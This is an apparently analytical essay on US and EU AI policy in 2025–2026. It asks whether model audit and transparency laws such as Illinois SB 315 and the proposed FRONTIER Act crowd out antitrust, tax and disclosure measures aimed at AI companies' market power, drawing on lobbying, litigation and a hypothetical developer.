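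Timing alone can't show whether audit laws crowd out structural measures. Suppose a state passes an audit law, and the number of antitrust and tax bills aimed at technology companies falls from six to three the next year. The audit law might have caused the drop, but if the number fell from six to two in a similar state without one, something else, such as an election, probably affected both states, and the law may even have prevented a larger drop. Similar states are also hard to find. California, New York and Illinois are large, Democratic-run states with busy legislatures, so they would probably consider more structural measures than most states whatever effect audits had.

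In the same week of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses and opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Companies and several governments had been asking for the delay, while the cloud investigations followed older complaints about how few firms dominate that market. Each step would probably have happened without the other, so the timing is weak evidence that attention to AI systems had been displacing attention to corporate power.

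### A shield in return for a document

In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some liability in exchange for disclosure. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, 2026).

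If Halden's model helped someone poison a city's water supply and 300 people died, the victims' families could ordinarily argue that Halden had been careless. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show at least recklessness if Halden had published the right documents on its website. Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that recklessness is an unusual standard for companies doing highly dangerous things. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

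This is the clearest case of a company trying to use transparency to remove a measure aimed at its incentives. But Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported another, SB 3261, which combined disclosure with liability by requiring developers to publish safety plans and making them liable if their models seriously harmed children.

Illinois didn't accept the trade. It passed an audit law, SB 315, that does not affect injured people's existing claims. OpenAI supported that law too, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) quotes the company calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country".

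### Audits in return for federal control

OpenAI has been more consistent in asking for one set of rules. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent California's governor a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), asking the state to treat companies that follow certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. SB 3444 had a similar clause and would have stopped applying altogether once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

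In July 2026 Lehane described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until Congress can adopt them nationally. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements, and warns that states adding much more would cause "policy creep".

A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, had already offered audits in exchange for limits on the states. Released on 4 June, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan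 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of this draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside audits, CBS News reported.

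If Congress passed a weak audit requirement that preempted a strong one in Illinois, the public would be worse off. But this is a different danger from the one that Vertesi and colleagues describe, because one rule about models would be replacing another. A freeze on state laws about AI development would presumably still let a state raise its capital gains tax or bring an antitrust case.

### Taxes and antitrust

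OpenAI suggested structural measures itself in April 2026, in a 13-page paper on industrial policy. It would have had little reason to do so if AI companies used model rules to keep such measures off the agenda. The paper proposed a public fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. It also suggested "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", corporate income or AI profits, as quoted in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026). Vertesi and colleagues also recommend taxing capital gains more heavily.

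A company can propose a tax without lobbying for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He thought a more serious effort would back the ideas with the industry's political money and lobbyists. The proposed fund might also make voters more protective of AI companies, since voters' payments from it would depend on the companies' profits.

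The companies have taken positions in antitrust cases when their own money was at stake. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and the Justice Department proposed making it sell its investments in AI companies. Anthropic, one of those companies, told the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. The department dropped the demand the following month. In April an OpenAI executive testified that the company would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale. Both positions can be explained by the companies' own interests, without assuming that either held a general view about breaking up companies.

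### Money spent against a transparency law

Some industry leaders appear to have opposed transparency laws, which they would have little reason to do if they saw the laws as harmless decoys. A political action committee called Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Goldman reports that the committee's biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI has also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 while legislators were debating it.

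Those efforts suggest that some people in the industry thought the laws would burden them. A defender of the displacement argument could reply that companies fight a strict bill and then praise the weaker version that passes, so only the weaker law diverts attention from their power. New York did cut its fines by 90 percent before its law took effect.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that has opposed Leading the Future in several races, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. A spokesman said the group could use the money only to educate the public about AI policy. The article also says that both groups want some guardrails and agree on protecting children online, so their disagreement isn't simply about whether to regulate AI.

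Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their spending on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, then a record for each (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million (The Next Web, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). Anthropic's lobbying that quarter covered topics including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

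These figures are weak evidence about displacement, because federal lobbying reports list a company's total spending and its topics but don't break the total down by topic. Companies also don't have to disclose which side they took. An outsider can't tell how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million paid for meetings about audits, or whether any of it paid for meetings about tax.

### An innocent reading and a strategic one

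OpenAI may believe what it says. Fifty different state deadlines for reporting an incident don't make a model sold in every state any safer. OpenAI may also think that testing a model before release protects people better than suing after a disaster. Lehane wants federal testing to prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". He also says that democratic governments, not the labs alone, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety.

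On the strategic reading, an audit costs a company of OpenAI's size little and gives it a report to show customers and, if Congress cooperates, relief from stricter state laws. If SB 3444 had passed, OpenAI could also have protected itself from some very large lawsuits by publishing the right documents.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act fits both readings. A better test is whether the company supports audits when it gets nothing in return. SB 315 is fairly close to such a case, since a state law can't override other states' rules and this one gives developers no protection from lawsuits. But OpenAI immediately used it to argue for a national law. In an article for the Daily Herald, Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, called SB 315 a playbook for "a harmonized federal framework". A more revealing test would be whether OpenAI would still back the FRONTIER Act's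 audits if Congress removed the section that overrides state law.

### Has structural action stalled?

In 2025 two American judges refused to break up large technology companies, for reasons unrelated to audits. In September Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome, though he barred exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine and its Gemini chatbot and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He was cautious partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with search engines. In November another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, ruling that Meta no longer had a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube.

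Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, says the Trump administration has dropped or settled major investigations into every company the group studied. It blames the companies' political donations and lobbying. If the group is right, money in politics has badly damaged structural action, and a senator who gave up on auditing models would not make those donations any less effective.

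The European Union has been more active. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the cloud investigations followed in November. In July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion for breaking its antitrust rules, according to a video report published with Baeza Garcia's article. The EU also has broader rules for AI models than any American state. This contradicts the simple prediction that governments that regulate models will give up on limiting market power.

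The Commission's cases don't rule out a smaller effect, since it might have brought more if it had not been writing guidance for model developers. Most of the cases also concern older businesses, such as search and social media. Regulators have done much less about the relationships between frontier developers and their investors. Britain's competition authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after concluding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but didn't control it. Vertesi and colleagues would say that regulators have therefore barely touched the most important network. But the British authority closed its inquiry because the partnership didn't meet the legal definition of a merger, and there is no sign that attention to models played a part.

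### Revenue that depends on how you count

Many news outlets reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $70 billion. In October, Axios reported that the figure was about $50 billion (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The higher figure included the full value of sales through OpenAI's partners, which is how Anthropic counts its own partner sales.

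Suppose a bank pays $100 to use Halden's model through a cloud company, which keeps $80 and passes on $20. Halden could count the whole $100 as revenue or only its own $20. Accounting rules can require either, depending on who controls the service the customer buys, so a reader who compares one company's $100 with another's $20 will badly misjudge their relative size. The method could also affect whether a developer has to follow the stricter part of the FRONTIER Act, which applies above $5 billion in revenue. A developer might have $6 billion by one method and $4 billion by the other.

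The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't have revealed any of this, because their transparency reports cover models and catastrophic risk. Securities law would, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to publish audited accounts, explain how it counts revenue, and describe its important contracts and its dealings with large shareholders. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public, so some of the best public information about the money behind AI may come from mandatory disclosure and audits.

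Regulators can also demand information that companies would not publish. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, after the agency ordered the companies to hand over information. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Testing a model would not have revealed these agreements, which resemble Halden's arrangement with its cloud investor. The public report left out many of the commercial terms, so readers could see the general pattern but lacked the details to compare the deals.

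A legislature could require disclosure of facts like these. Each large developer would have to publish its revenue by a standard method, name any customer or supplier that accounts for more than a tenth of its business, and list its investors' rights to its models. These disclosures would not help anyone build a weapon. Companies would object, correctly, that they help competitors, but public companies already have to make many disclosures that do.

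### The testing framework nobody can read

The US government, like AI companies, withholds information about AI testing. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring, the order sets no computing-power threshold for the models it covers and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. In July, Lehane wrote that the government was already testing models, although it hadn't finished the framework, which he expected by early August. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials still wouldn't disclose details.

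This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the government is using its influence. If Halden delays a release by three weeks, they can't tell whether officials found a dangerous flaw, wanted the model for themselves first or asked for some unrelated favour. They also can't tell whether a competitor got easier treatment.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since the government's hacking tests have to stay confidential to be useful. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing models, the time limits or the names of the offices that decide. State AI laws can't force the release of this information, because they bind developers and a state can't make a federal agency publish its procedures. People can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, though agencies may withhold classified information and trade secrets. A state might get further by requiring developers to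 disclose whether a government agency tested a model before release and whether the agency asked for changes, unless federal law forbids the disclosure.

Under the framework, officials may be exercising power over companies, or companies over officials, through model testing itself. This also complicates the idea that testing distracts from political power, since a critic who ignored the tests for that reason could miss how power is being used.

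### What record-keeping does to the staff

Rules that cover a company's contracts and decisions would require it to keep more records, and keeping them changes how people work. Philip Agre argued in the 1990s that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) draw on this idea in *Accountability Capture*, using the title phrase to describe how an organisation reshapes its work to produce records for someone who may question it.

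In a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit, so an auditor who looked only at the records would have concluded that the organisation met its targets.

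The records also gave managers a new way to watch their staff. Forty-seven of the 100 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". Suppose Halden has to log every objection raised during a safety review. An auditor could then see whether managers overruled the safety team, but the managers could also see which engineer objects most often and hold it against them when deciding on promotions. A duty meant to restrain the company could give its managers more power over the people most likely to report a problem.

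The survey can't show how often this happens at frontier developers. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform. Most had five years' experience or less, and they worked in fields such as commerce and finance. Only 31% said their organisation kept records for legal or regulatory reasons, so much of the monitoring would have happened without any law. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit how organisations can use accountability records to monitor workers. In Halden's case, the simplest protection might be to show the auditor the names beside the objections but hide those names from the managers who decide on pay.

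### The first three premises

The evidence supports the premise that people have limited attention and political effort, at least in Congress. In mid-September, the House gave scarce floor time to electricity costs ahead of audits. It passed a bill that would make state utility regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need, while the FRONTIER Act and the eleven bills that Saxena counted were still waiting for a vote.

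Total attention to AI policy can also grow, so more work on audits doesn't have to mean less on antitrust. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and their earnings in the last quarter were 38% higher than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). These figures reflect the efforts of companies rather than campaigners, but they suggest that overall interest in AI policy was rising.

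Nobody seems to have measured how much of that effort goes to scrutinizing models, though three state laws and a large body of research show that plenty of people work on it. A researcher could sort foundations' published grants by subject and year, then ask applicants whether they had changed their proposals to suit funders. OpenAI complicates the question by funding structural work itself. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the company received more than 400 responses to its ideas on tax and economic reform and was choosing grant recipients. If economists study AI taxes with OpenAI's money, the subject gets more attention, but they may be less willing to propose a tax that OpenAI would oppose.

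The EU regulates models and pursues market power at the same time, which contradicts the broadest form of the claim that attention to models weakens structural action. The narrower claim, that governments would do more about power if they did less about models, is untested. SB 3444 shows that a company was willing to make the trade, but Illinois refused. In Burnat and Davidson's model, audits, liability and rules that make it easier to change supplier each reduce harm, so a government would have no reason to choose only one. But the model covers how a vendor would respond, not how legislators divide their time. Asking the sponsors of the Illinois audit law and their staff what they would have worked on instead could tell us more.
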